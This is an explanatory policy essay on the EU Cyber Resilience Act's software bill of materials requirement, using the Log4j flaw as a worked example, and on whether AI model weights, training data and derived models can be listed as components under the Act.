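# The EU Cyber Resilience Act's software bill of materials as a model for disclosing AI training data and components

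## What a software bill of materials does, and how an AI model is built

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal, machine-readable record of the components in a piece of software and how they relate to one another. Most modern software consists largely of parts that its seller did not write. *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to draw one up for their products. Several governments and researchers now want a similar list for artificial intelligence, covering the data used to build a model, the earlier models it came from and any further training it has had. Whether the Act's requirement is a good pattern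 for that list depends on what makes an SBOM useful for ordinary software and how closely an AI model resembles such software.

### What the list contains

The current idea of a minimum SBOM comes from the United States. Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021 gave the Department of Commerce sixty days to define one. The department's telecommunications office, the NTIA, had been working on the question with industry since 2018, and the department published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) that July, with seven data fields. On 29 July 2026, CISA and seventeen partner bodies replaced it with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which has seventeen fields. Eight of these describe each component, and the right-hand column below shows how an SBOM author might fill them in for Log4j, a free library that records what a running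 Java program does.

| Field | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component name | The name its producer gave it | log4j-core |
| Version | The producer's label for this release | 2.14.1 |
| Producer | Whoever created it | Apache Software Foundation |
| Identifiers | A key for looking it up in databases | `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` |
| Hash value | A fingerprint computed from the file | A string of 64 characters |
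| Hash algorithm | The method that produced the fingerprint | SHA-256 |
| Dependency relationship | Which component needs which | The search engine Solr includes log4j-core |
| Licence | The terms of use | Apache-2.0 |

The hash field is new since 2021. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a recipient can check whether the file they have is the one listed. "Producer" replaces "supplier", which left it unclear whether to name a component's author or its distributor. The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when, with which tool, at what stage of the software's life, and who digitally signed it. Software does most of the reading and writing of SBOMs, usually in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

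### A flaw in a common library

Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the project accepted a contributed feature that let a log message trigger a lookup on another computer. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, nobody with the right security experience had examined what the feature made possible. An attacker who got a line of text into a log, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code.

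An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the foundation on 24 November 2021. News of it reached social media on 9 December. The next day the foundation released a fix and published the flaw's number, CVE-2021-44228, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum.

Everyone who ran Java software then had to find out where Log4j was, and there was no customer list to help them. Google (2021) counted over 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public repository for Java, or roughly 4 per cent of the total. Most of their developers had never chosen Log4j. In an earlier count, which included a sister module that later proved harmless, Google found the library more than one level down, as a component of a component, in over 80 per cent of cases, and five levels down in a majority.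 One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board it had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

Now take a firm that sells forty Java products and keeps an SBOM for each.

1. The firm reads the foundation's notice. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* the vulnerable range is Log4j 2 up to and including version 2.14.1, and a later correction to the catalogue narrowed the flaw to the module log4j-core.
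2. It searches the forty SBOMs for that module's identifier and notes the version in each match. Precision matters here, because a search for the bare word "log4j" raises false alarms. In the product-by-product list kept by Cox, in *Apache projects affected by log4j CVE-2021-44228*, Solr needed an update to version 8.11.1, while Spark and ZooKeeper were safe because they used the older Log4j 1, and XMLBeans was safe because it used only the module log4j-api.
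3. It follows the dependency relationships. Where the firm's own code calls Log4j, the firm can swap the library itself. Where a supplier's component brings Log4j in, the firm has to wait for the supplier, and in the meantime it can delete the one file that holds the vulnerable code.
4. It upgrades, rebuilds the products, ships them and issues a new SBOM for each. Then it does this again, because researchers kept finding further flaws. By 28 December the advice in the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j 2* was version 2.17.1 for Java 8 and later, 2.12.4 for Java 7 and 2.3.2 for Java 6. A separate flaw in Log4j 1.2 had also come to light on 14 December, so the products that the first search cleared needed a second look.

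An SBOM makes this sequence possible, but there is little evidence that anyone followed it in December 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none of them reported having used one to find Log4j. The board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of tools for reading the lists. CISA said in 2025 that organisations with SBOMs had reported a "relatively straightforward and efficient response", but it named none of them. Both accounts could be true, since the board had ninety days and did not reach every sector. The board's account deserves more weight, however, because it did the interviews and CISA was making the case for SBOMs. The lists of 2021 were probably not yet good enough for finding Log4j, and better tools would address the board's criticisms more directly than several of the fields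 added in 2026 do.

### Five conditions

The worked example succeeds because the software has separable parts, the list of those parts is complete, outside information is linked to each part, problems in each part can be fixed, and the list can be checked.

A developer can replace one component of a program, such as log4j-core, with a newer version without rewriting the rest. The Department of Commerce had this in mind when it described a component as a "freestanding, trackable unit of software". Even in ordinary code, the boundary between components can blur because programmers copy code from one another. CISA lets the author list the copied code as if it were a separate component, which works because someone can still identify the copied lines.

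CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a recipient can conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed. The 2021 elements called only for top-level dependencies, which a product uses directly. According to Google's figures, such a list would have missed most instances of Log4j. The 2026 version also covers transitive dependencies, which are the components that other components pull in. When an SBOM has a gap, CISA also wants to know whether the author lacks the information or is withholding it.

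For about eight years, an SBOM entry for Log4j 2 would have alarmed nobody. In December 2021 a flaw in it was added to the public catalogue, and the firm could learn that it had a problem without any change to its SBOM. The Department of Commerce called the SBOM the "glue" that connects outside data to a product. The connection depends on a shared identifier and on researchers who find flaws and file them under it. Suppliers can also publish machine-readable advisories, for example to state that a product contains the vulnerable part but that an attacker cannot reach the flaw.

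A firm that finds a vulnerable component still needs a way to fix it, which for Log4j meant upgrading to a fixed version. But fixes spread slowly. By 19 December 2021, only a quarter of the packages in Google's corrected count had a fixed version. Across all critical advisories for Maven packages, 48 per cent of affected packages had a fix.

A signature shows that an SBOM comes from its stated author and hasn't been altered since, but not that its contents are correct. To check the contents, a recipient can run a binary analysis tool, which examines the finished program for known components missing from the list. CISA mentions such tools but leaves accuracy and completeness outside its minimum elements, so an SBOM can include all seventeen fields and still be wrong. Even so, an outsider who has the program can start checking the SBOM against it, which matters for the comparison with AI.

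### The argument from analogy

The argument for extending SBOMs to AI is that AI products are software made from other people's parts. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, quote CISA's 2023 position that "since AI is software", models and their dependencies, including data, belong in SBOMs. A seller who builds on third-party components inherits their defects, and a buyer who does not know what the components are cannot respond when a defect is found. Sellers of AI products build on third-party models and datasets as well as third-party code, so on this argument they should list those too. Friedman and Leiserson also expect benefits outside emergencies, since buyers who know where a model came from can avoid badly sourced ones.

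In 2026, CISA applied its minimum elements for a software bill of materials to AI software, but conceded that AI systems may have components the elements do not capture. It left AI-specific fields to other documents. It also allowed authors to omit "non-code files", which could describe both a training dataset and the file that holds a trained model.

Much of any AI product is ordinary software. An SBOM covers the interface, the networking code and the libraries that run the model in the same way it covers Log4j. The fact that AI is software is a weaker reason to expect an SBOM to work for models and data. A list of components helped in the Log4j case because the five conditions held, and whether they also hold for models and data depends on how people make models.

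### How a model is made

A language model consists of a fairly short program that programmers write and a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. The program lays out a network of arithmetic operations that use the weights. There are usually billions of weights, and they account for nearly all the differences in behaviour between models.

Developers first collect web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, text generated by other models. They filter this data, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind to use. In the next stage, pretraining, the model's weights start out random. The model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. The training program measures the error, *L*, and adjusts each weight *w* to *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight and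 η is a small step size. This repeats over trillions of fragments until the predictions are good. A single passage may shift millions of weights by tiny amounts, and later passages shift the same weights again.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions politely or reading legal contracts. It can alter every weight. Another method, which needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to use alongside them. In the common low-rank kind, the developer adds the product of two thin tables, *BA*, to a table of weights, *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The developer can ship the adapter as a separate file, which a user can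 remove, or ship only the sum, *W* + *BA*. A recipient cannot identify the adapter from the sum alone.

Merging needs no further training. A developer combines the weights of two models with the same layout number by number, in the simplest case by averaging them. The merged model often has some of the abilities of both.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers and sometimes picks up its tendencies and errors too. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. When the student learns from text alone, the developer can send the teacher questions and keep the replies without having a copy of the teacher.

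### A program that summarises medical notes

A hypothetical example combines several of these stages. A small firm sells a desktop program that summarises medical notes and runs offline on doctors' own computers. The firm did not train the model inside it. One company pretrained a general language model and released the weights. A second developer used a larger model, available only over the internet, to write several thousand summaries of sample medical notes. That developer then fine-tuned the released weights on those summaries and posted the resulting model on a public site. The firm downloaded that model and included it in its installer.

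An SBOM for the program can record the code libraries in the usual way, and the file of weights with a name, a version, a producer and a hash. The bundled model was trained to summarise on text written by the larger model, but none of the larger model's files are on the doctor's computer, so a scan of the installed program will not find it. If someone discovered a year later that the larger model tends to leave drug doses out of its summaries, the firm's customers would have good reason to ask whether their program does the same, but the firm may never have known which model wrote the training text.

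## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for most hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It excludes some products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, and anything made solely for defence. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another company wrote the code. Part I of Annex I sets requirements for the product itself, which must, for example, reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Part II sets requirements for how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, and its first point contains the SBOM requirement.

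### The minimum list

Under that point, manufacturers must "identify and document vulnerabilities and components" in their products, partly by drawing up an SBOM. It must be in a "commonly used and machine-readable format" and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". Article 3(39) of the Act defines an SBOM as "a formal record containing details and supply chain relationships of components" in the product's software, so a router's SBOM includes its firmware but not its chips. The Act doesn't specify which details the record should contain and has no equivalent of CISA's seventeen fields, so a manufacturer could argue that a valid file with little more than component names is enough.

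Suppose a firm sells a server program for storing office records and builds it on three outside components, which have components of their own.

```
Records server (the product)
├── Solr (search engine)
│   └── log4j-core
├── Web framework
│   └── Template library
└── PDF reader
    └── Image decoder
        └── Compression library (in the customer's operating system)
            └── C library (in the customer's operating system)
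```

The minimum SBOM lists Solr, the web framework and the PDF reader. It leaves out three components that the firm ships to every customer: log4j-core, the template library and the image decoder. It also leaves out the two libraries that the program loads from the customer's operating system. A firm that searched this SBOM for log4j-core in December 2021 would not have found it.

Manufacturers are still responsible for components they have not listed. Article 13(8) requires them to handle the vulnerabilities of a product "including its components", with no limit on depth. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a non-binding staff document, confirms that the duty covers the whole product and everything built into it. A manufacturer that keeps only the minimum list would therefore have to fix flaws in components it has no record of. The duty to "identify and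 document" components has no depth limit either, so an authority could reasonably expect some record of the deeper ones, but the Act does not specify its form.

### Who sees the SBOM

Annex VII, point 2(b), of the Act requires the manufacturer to include the SBOM in the technical documentation, the file of evidence that the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the requirements. The manufacturer must draw up this file before the product goes on the market and update it at least until support ends. Article 13(13) requires the manufacturer to keep the file for at least ten years after the product goes on the market or for the support period, whichever is longer. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against the Act, can obtain the file through a reasoned request under Article 13(22), but must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

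Annex VII mentions the SBOM twice, and the two passages are hard to reconcile. Point 2(b) includes it in the technical documentation, while point 8 includes it "where applicable", after a reasoned request from an authority that needs it to check compliance. The manufacturer has to draw up an SBOM on either reading, but the difference matters for notified bodies, the independent assessors that must examine certain sensitive products, such as firewalls, before they go on sale. A notified body works from the technical documentation, so it routinely sees the SBOM if point 2(b) governs but might not if point 8 does. Most products need no such examination. Their manufacturers assess them in-house, and nobody outside the company has to see the SBOM unless an authority asks.

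Customers have no right to see the SBOM. Recital 77, in the Act's preamble, states that an SBOM can help people who buy and operate software, but that manufacturers need not make it public. If a manufacturer decides to share the SBOM with users, it must tell them where to find it (Annex II, point 9). Technical documentation is generally secret, but the European Commission notes one exception. Makers of free and open-source software in the Act's "important" categories, which include browsers, password managers and operating systems, may assess their own products if they publish the documentation. On the first reading of Annex VII, that documentation would include the SBOM.

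Companies that buy components are in a slightly better position. A supplier whose product is meant to go inside other products must give buyers the information they need to meet Annex I and complete their own documentation. But the buyer's SBOM only has to go one level down, and this low minimum can also reduce what suppliers tell buyers. The company that sells the PDF reader in the example could decline to name the image decoder, arguing that the records firm can comply without knowing about it.

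### How the SBOM supports the other duties

*SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, calls the SBOM a "key mechanism" for managing vulnerabilities, supplier risk and regulatory compliance. Several of the Act's other duties are hard to meet without one.

Article 13(5) requires the firm to exercise due diligence before it builds the PDF reader into its product, so that the component does not compromise the product's security. This also applies to free software that volunteers maintain. The firm can check whether the component has a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. It can also look at the component's history of security updates, search public vulnerability databases or run its own tests, and it should check riskier components more thoroughly. The European Commission also suggests reviewing the component's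 SBOM "when available", since the supplier is free to withhold it.

Suppose that in 2028 a researcher finds a flaw in the image decoder. The firm keeps a fuller SBOM than the minimum and finds the decoder in it. Article 13(6) of the Act requires the firm to report the flaw to the decoder's maintainer and to deal with it in its own product. If the firm writes a patch, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. If the decoder is itself a product under the Act, its manufacturer must also deal with the flaw, and the firm can rely on that work. Otherwise, the European Commission expects the firm to find another way, such as disabling the affected feature, replacing the decoder or patching it without help.

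Not every flawed component listed in an SBOM needs a patch. The Commission's staff give the example of a Wi-Fi router whose firmware contains a flawed library but never calls its functions. The manufacturer may record the flaw and remove the library in its next regular release. An SBOM can show that a flawed component is present, but someone still has to examine the product to find out whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

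These duties last for the support period, which the manufacturer sets based on how long people are likely to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Security updates are normally free, and each one must stay available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later. If a component's maker stops supporting it before the product's support period ends, and a flaw then appears that the manufacturer cannot adequately contain in another way, the manufacturer must patch or replace the component. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance of July 2026 makes the manufacturer responsible for its own product but not for whether each open-source component separately complies with the Act.

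If attackers begin to exploit the flaw, Article 14 requires the firm to send an early warning to ENISA and a national incident response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, through a platform that ENISA runs. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The firm must also inform the affected users. If the decoder is on the EU market as a separate product, its manufacturer must also notify the authorities. A manufacturer whose product contains the decoder in a form that attackers cannot exploit does not have to notify the authorities, but it must still tell the decoder's maintainer.

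The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, not when the flaw becomes public. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the July guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A firm with a full SBOM can reach that point sooner than a competitor that does not know what its product contains. On its own, Article 14 would therefore reward the competitor for not checking. The duties to identify components and test products regularly remove much of that advantage, because a manufacturer that avoids checking may breach them.

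### Fines

Member States write the detailed rules on penalties, within three ceilings set by Article 64 of the Act. Each ceiling is a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to meet Annex I, Article 13 or Article 14 | €15 million or 2.5 per cent |
| Failing to meet various other duties, including those on the content and updating of technical documentation | €10 million or 2 per cent |
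| Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €5 million or 1 per cent |

The SBOM requirement is in Annex I, so a manufacturer that never draws one up risks the highest fine. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the ceiling would be €50 million. If the company drew up an SBOM but sent the authority a misleading copy, the ceiling would be €20 million. An SBOM that omitted a top-level dependency would also breach Annex I. Leaving out log4j-core in the earlier example would breach neither rule, because the required minimum does not cover it.

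Whoever sets the fine must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how large the company is. An authority that finds the technical documentation missing or incomplete must first order the manufacturer to correct it. If the manufacturer does not, the Member State must restrict sales of the product or have it withdrawn or recalled. Open-source software stewards, such as foundations that give a project lasting support without selling it, face no fines under the Act.

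### Format and content

Article 13(24) lets the Commission specify the format and elements of the SBOM through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under committee scrutiny. The Commission is not obliged to do so and has no deadline, whereas the Act gave it until 11 December 2025 to describe the categories of important and critical products. In *SBOM Requirements in the EU’s CRA (Cyber Resilience Act)*, an article for the SBOM software company FOSSA, Turner reports that the Commission had adopted no implementing act on SBOMs by September 2026. Turner takes "commonly used and machine-readable" to mean CycloneDX or SPDX.

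An implementing act could clearly require version numbers and hashes, but it is less certain that it could also require transitive dependencies. The words "at the very least" allow a longer list, though a power over "format and elements" might not extend to how many levels of dependencies the list must cover.

For now, the most detailed official guidance is Part 2 of Technical Guideline TR-03183, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI wrote the guideline to show manufacturers early on what kind of requirements the Act would bring. It published the first version of Part 2 in July 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and the current version, 2.1.0, in August 2025. The guideline is much more specific than the Act, but it is not binding. A slide in the BSI's *Technical Guideline on SBOM* (2024) describes it as "Recommended, not obligatory".

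| | Cyber Resilience Act | BSI guideline, version 2.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Commonly used and machine-readable | CycloneDX 1.6 or later, or SPDX 3.0.1 or later |
| Depth | Top-level dependencies | Every path, at least as far as the first component that the manufacturer does not deliver |
| Details of each component | None named | Several required fields, with licences and hashes among them |
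| Known vulnerabilities | Documented, in no fixed place | Not allowed in the SBOM |
| New SBOM | When the technical documentation needs updating | For every version of the software |

The difference in depth matters most for the records server. Under FOSSA's account of the BSI rule, the firm would have to follow each branch of the tree through everything it delivers. It would list log4j-core, the template library and the image decoder, and then the compression library, which is the first component on that branch to come from the customer's operating system. It could stop there and omit the C library. The SBOM would have seven entries instead of three, and a search for log4j-core would find it.

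The BSI bans vulnerability data from the SBOM because that data keeps changing while the components of a given version do not. BSI (2025) wants manufacturers to publish what they know about vulnerabilities in separate security advisories, and to reissue the SBOM for an existing version only to correct it or add information about components. A component that changes must get a new version number.

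The guideline also requires the SBOM to list executable files, archives and "logical" components, and lets its author choose whether to list any other file. When a supplier has combined several components so that they can no longer be separated, the BSI recommends listing the originals anyway and omitting any information lost in the process, such as their file names and hashes. This is possible only if the author knows what the originals were.

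Like the BSI, the French, Czech and Italian cybersecurity agencies want more than the Act's minimum. All four are among the bodies that issued the 2026 minimum elements with CISA, which cover transitive dependencies and form a longer list than EU law requires.

Harmonised standards may eventually provide a common European answer. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for these standards, including one on vulnerability handling, the part of Annex I that contains the SBOM requirement. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission originally expected the standards bodies to adopt the vulnerability-handling standard by 30 August 2026. In July 2026, according to Turner, it proposed moving the deadline for the general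 standards to the end of October and for the product-specific ones to the end of December. As of September, no references to any of the standards had appeared in the Official Journal.

Manufacturers do not have to follow a harmonised standard and can show compliance in other ways. A standard that included transitive dependencies would therefore put pressure on manufacturers to list them without changing the legal minimum. Many would probably follow it, since the presumption of conformity would save them from having to justify their own approach. But a company that wanted to keep its list short could still rely on the wording of Annex I.

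### Mapping the Union's dependence on components

Nearly all of the Act's SBOM provisions concern one product at a time, but Article 13(25) allows a wider use. ADCO, a group the Act sets up with representatives from the national market surveillance authorities, may decide to assess how far the EU and its Member States depend on particular software components, especially open-source ones. It chooses one or more categories of product, and the national authorities may then ask manufacturers in those categories for their SBOMs. The authorities can pass combined, anonymised results to ADCO, which reports on the assessment to the group through which Member States cooperate on cybersecurity.

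If the authorities collected SBOMs from 200 router manufacturers, they might find the same encryption library in 150 of them, which no single manufacturer could discover from its own list. Governments could then help fund the library's maintenance or plan their response to a serious flaw in it. Nobody had this kind of information about Log4j before a serious flaw in it was disclosed in December 2021.

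The minimum list would make such an assessment much less useful. If every manufacturer supplied only its top-level dependencies, the authorities would count popular frameworks and miss the small libraries underneath them. A component like log4j-core could be in most products but appear in few SBOMs. A short list is partly a private risk for a single manufacturer, because it can scan its own product whenever it needs to. An authority surveying a whole market depends on what manufacturers have written down, so the case for requiring transitive dependencies is stronger here than anywhere else in the Act.

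### When the duties apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on appointing the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the SBOM |

These dates have not changed so far. The Commission's July 2026 guidance did not change any dates or obligations, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus package of changes to EU digital law in November 2025, but in September 2026 Orrick and Turner both still gave December 2027 as the date for the main obligations, and neither mentioned a change to the SBOM requirement.

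For fifteen months, manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities but need not keep an SBOM. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027, however old. The European Commission accepts that a manufacturer may be unable to investigate some of these, for instance because it can no longer obtain the components or recreate the system that built the program. The manufacturer must still notify the authorities when it learns of an attack. The Act does not require SBOMs for these older products, but companies that already keep them will find it easier to comply with the reporting duty.

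Some software could stay on sale well beyond 2027 without an SBOM. Products already on the market by 11 December 2027 have to meet the remaining requirements only if they undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I or alters the product's intended purpose. For hardware, the rule applies to each unit, so a router that leaves the factory in 2028 must comply even if the model dates from 2025. For software, Orrick reports that the Commission counts only the first supply of a version as placing it on the market, not later downloads. A firm that first sells its records server in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version, and release minor updates to it, for years before having to draw up an SBOM.

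## Which AI systems the Act reaches, and whether weights and training data count as components

An AI product needs an SBOM under the Cyber Resilience Act only if the Act covers it. The Act has no separate category for AI, so the test for whether it covers a language model is the same as for a spreadsheet program or a video doorbell. If the product is covered, the manufacturer must work out which of its parts are "components". The Act defines that term by reference to hardware and software and doesn't mention models or data.

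### Software the user receives and software run elsewhere

Under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, whether the Act covers a program depends on where the program runs. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive and then run on their side. A program that stays on the seller's computers, and that users reach only over a network, is normally a service outside the Act. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear because it mentioned "download or remote access" together when explaining how sellers make software available. This could have suggested that a purely remote program was a product too.

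The guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably follow the guidance anyway, because they have no other shared interpretation.

Some remote software falls within the Act. Article 3(1) treats a product's "remote data processing solutions" as part of the product, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* sets out the Commission's test for them. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must need it to perform one of its functions, and the software must be developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that needs a database or programming interface provided by its maker's own service. Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The Commission's five examples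 include a banking app, a smart thermostat and an industrial robot, but no chatbot.

The Act does not cover a manufacturer's internal systems, among which Orrick lists staff databases, software build pipelines and the systems that distribute security updates. By the same reasoning, the Act probably does not cover the computers a company uses to train its model, even when it covers the computers that run the finished model for users.

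### Five cases

| Product | Does the Act cover it? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop program with a bundled model | Yes, unless it is a medical device | Text and guidance |
| Phone app that calls its maker's own remote model | Yes, with the remote service | Text and guidance for the service, inference for its place in the SBOM |
| Phone app that calls another company's model | The app, but not the model service | Text |
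| Chatbot used only in a browser | No | Guidance |
| Weights published free for download | Probably not if nobody monetises them, otherwise unclear | Inference |

The program that summarises medical notes runs on the doctor's own computer, so it is supplied software. The Act can cover it even though it works offline, because an indirect connection is enough if it is part of the product's intended or foreseeable use. Under Recital 9, connections made through files count, and the program reads its notes from files on a computer that can join a network. A more serious doubt is whether the program is a medical device, which the Act excludes. It may be one if the firm markets it as an aid to diagnosis or treatment. If the firm sells it only for clerical work, the firm is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the model it downloaded.

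Suppose instead that the firm sells a phone app and runs the model on its own servers. The app cannot summarise anything without the servers, which is almost exactly the situation in recital 11, so the model service is part of the product. Since the Act's SBOM covers the components in a product's software, it should list the libraries on the server as well as those on the phone, though this follows from reading two definitions together and not from an express rule.

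An app might also use a small model on the device to summarise short notes and send long ones to a larger model on the server. The ORC Working Group's *What is considered remote data processing?* (2025), an unreviewed draft answer from an open-source community, would count a remote feature as remote data processing even if the device can provide it alone. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which remote processing counts only if the product would lose a function without it. The firm would do better to argue about how the function is defined. If the small model cannot handle long notes, summarising them is a function that depends on the server.

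If the app calls another company's model, recital 12 excludes the model service because the firm has neither designed the remote software nor taken responsibility for its development. The firm must still consider the service when it assesses the app's security risks, and the March draft covers external dependencies and integrated components under a single heading on risk assessment and due diligence. But the firm does not have to list what is behind the other company's interface, and usually could not do so.

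Some cases fall between these two apps. Recital 11 includes software developed "on behalf of" the manufacturer, so a model commissioned from another company could be covered. A firm might also download published weights and run them on rented servers with its own serving program. That service probably counts as the firm's remote data processing, with someone else's model inside it. A competitor that pays for access to the same model through its developer's interface would have no such duty, even though the two apps could give identical answers and fail in identical ways. This boundary is therefore a poor fit for a rule meant to tell people what is in an AI product.

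A chatbot used only in a browser is outside the Act because the user never receives software to operate. Recital 12 refers instead to Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2, which sets security duties for medium-sized and larger providers of cloud services. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have phone apps that cannot answer without the remote model, so the Act covers each company's model service as far as its app needs it. The website may well use the same model as the app. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticizes the final guidance for leaving the overlap with NIS2 unresolved, so these companies may have to meet both sets of rules for the same servers.

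### Weights published free of charge

The Act covers anything supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include products that are given away. Recital 18 is more lenient towards free and open-source software, whose supply counts as commercial only if the manufacturer monetises it. Orrick explains that a manufacturer can do this without charging users, for instance by using the software to monetise other products or services. A university group that posts weights and earns nothing from them is therefore outside the Act if the weights are open-source software, but a company that posts weights to attract customers to its paid service might not be. Under recital 20, a website does not become a distributor merely by hosting the files.

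It is doubtful whether weights can be open-source software. Article 3(48) requires software "the source code of which is openly shared", under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and it is unclear what the source code of a weights file would be. There may be none, since nobody wrote the weights in a programming language. The source may instead be the training code and training data, with the weights as the compiled output. Most developers who publish weights withhold at least the data, so most of their models would then fail the definition. Or the weights themselves could count as the source, because other developers work on them directly when they fine-tune or merge a model. This last view matches how people use published models, but not the European Commission's March draft, which describes source code as instructions and statements in a programming language.

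The final guidance is more permissive about where developers share their code, but that does not help with a file that contains no code. The licence can also be an obstacle. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone the right to use the software.

Under the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the exemptions for open general-purpose AI models depend on publishing the model's parameters, "including the weights", and information on its architecture and use. The AI Act's recital on open source begins "Software and data, including models". Recital 17 of the Cyber Resilience Act has a very similar sentence but omits "including models". The omission may mean little, because that Act is not about AI, but it gives no textual reason to apply the AI Act's test there.

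If weights are not software, a file of weights on its own is not a product, and whoever posts it has no duties under the Act. If they are software but not open-source software, a company that posts them in the course of its business loses the open-source exemption and could owe the full duties of a manufacturer, including the SBOM. Treating weights as software in order to include them in SBOMs would therefore also burden some of the developers who give them away. A release that nobody monetises would probably fall outside the Act on either reading, because it is hard to describe as commercial. For companies that release weights as part of a business, neither the Act nor the accounts of the guidance published by Orrick and cyberresilienceact.eu settle which reading applies.

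Many releases also include a program for running the model. That program is software on any reading of the Act, so the company's position on it does not depend on how weights are classified.

### Are weights a component?

The same difficulty arises for a manufacturer that builds a model into its product. Article 3(6) defines a component as "software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information ...". The developer who posted the medical summarising model clearly intended others to build it into their systems, so its file of weights is a component if it counts as software. Article 3(4) defines software as the part of such a system "which consists of computer code". In the March draft, the European Commission explained that computer code can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which a computer must first compile or interpret.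 According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance also covers both.

On a literal reading, weights are neither software nor hardware. The processor executes a program, which reads the weights as numbers to multiply, much as a photo editor reads an image. Other parts of the Act also distinguish software from data. Recital 17 mentions "software and data", and the Annex I requirement to protect a product against unauthorised changes lists data, commands, programs and configuration separately.

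The case for counting weights rests mainly on the Act's purpose. The European Union describes the Act's requirements as technology-neutral in recital 8, and in recital 11 it wants manufacturers to secure products "in their entirety". For example, if a product includes a spam filter made of ten thousand rules written by programmers at another company, the filter is a third-party component and belongs in the SBOM. If that company then replaces the rules with a trained model that does the same job, under the literal reading the SBOM would no longer list the part that decides what is spam, even though that part is now harder to inspect.

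Supporters of the broader reading can also cite the March draft's treatment of printers. The draft counts drivers that a customer downloads separately as part of the printer, because it cannot print without them, and a language program likewise cannot produce a sentence without its weights. But the Commission used that reasoning to decide which software belongs to a product, not whether something is software. A printer also needs ink, which is not software. The AI Act's wording gives supporters a better argument. Its recitals call AI models "essential components of AI systems", and Article 15 refers to "pre-trained components". However, the two laws do not share a definition of "component", and the AI Act's recitals do not say that a model consists of computer code.

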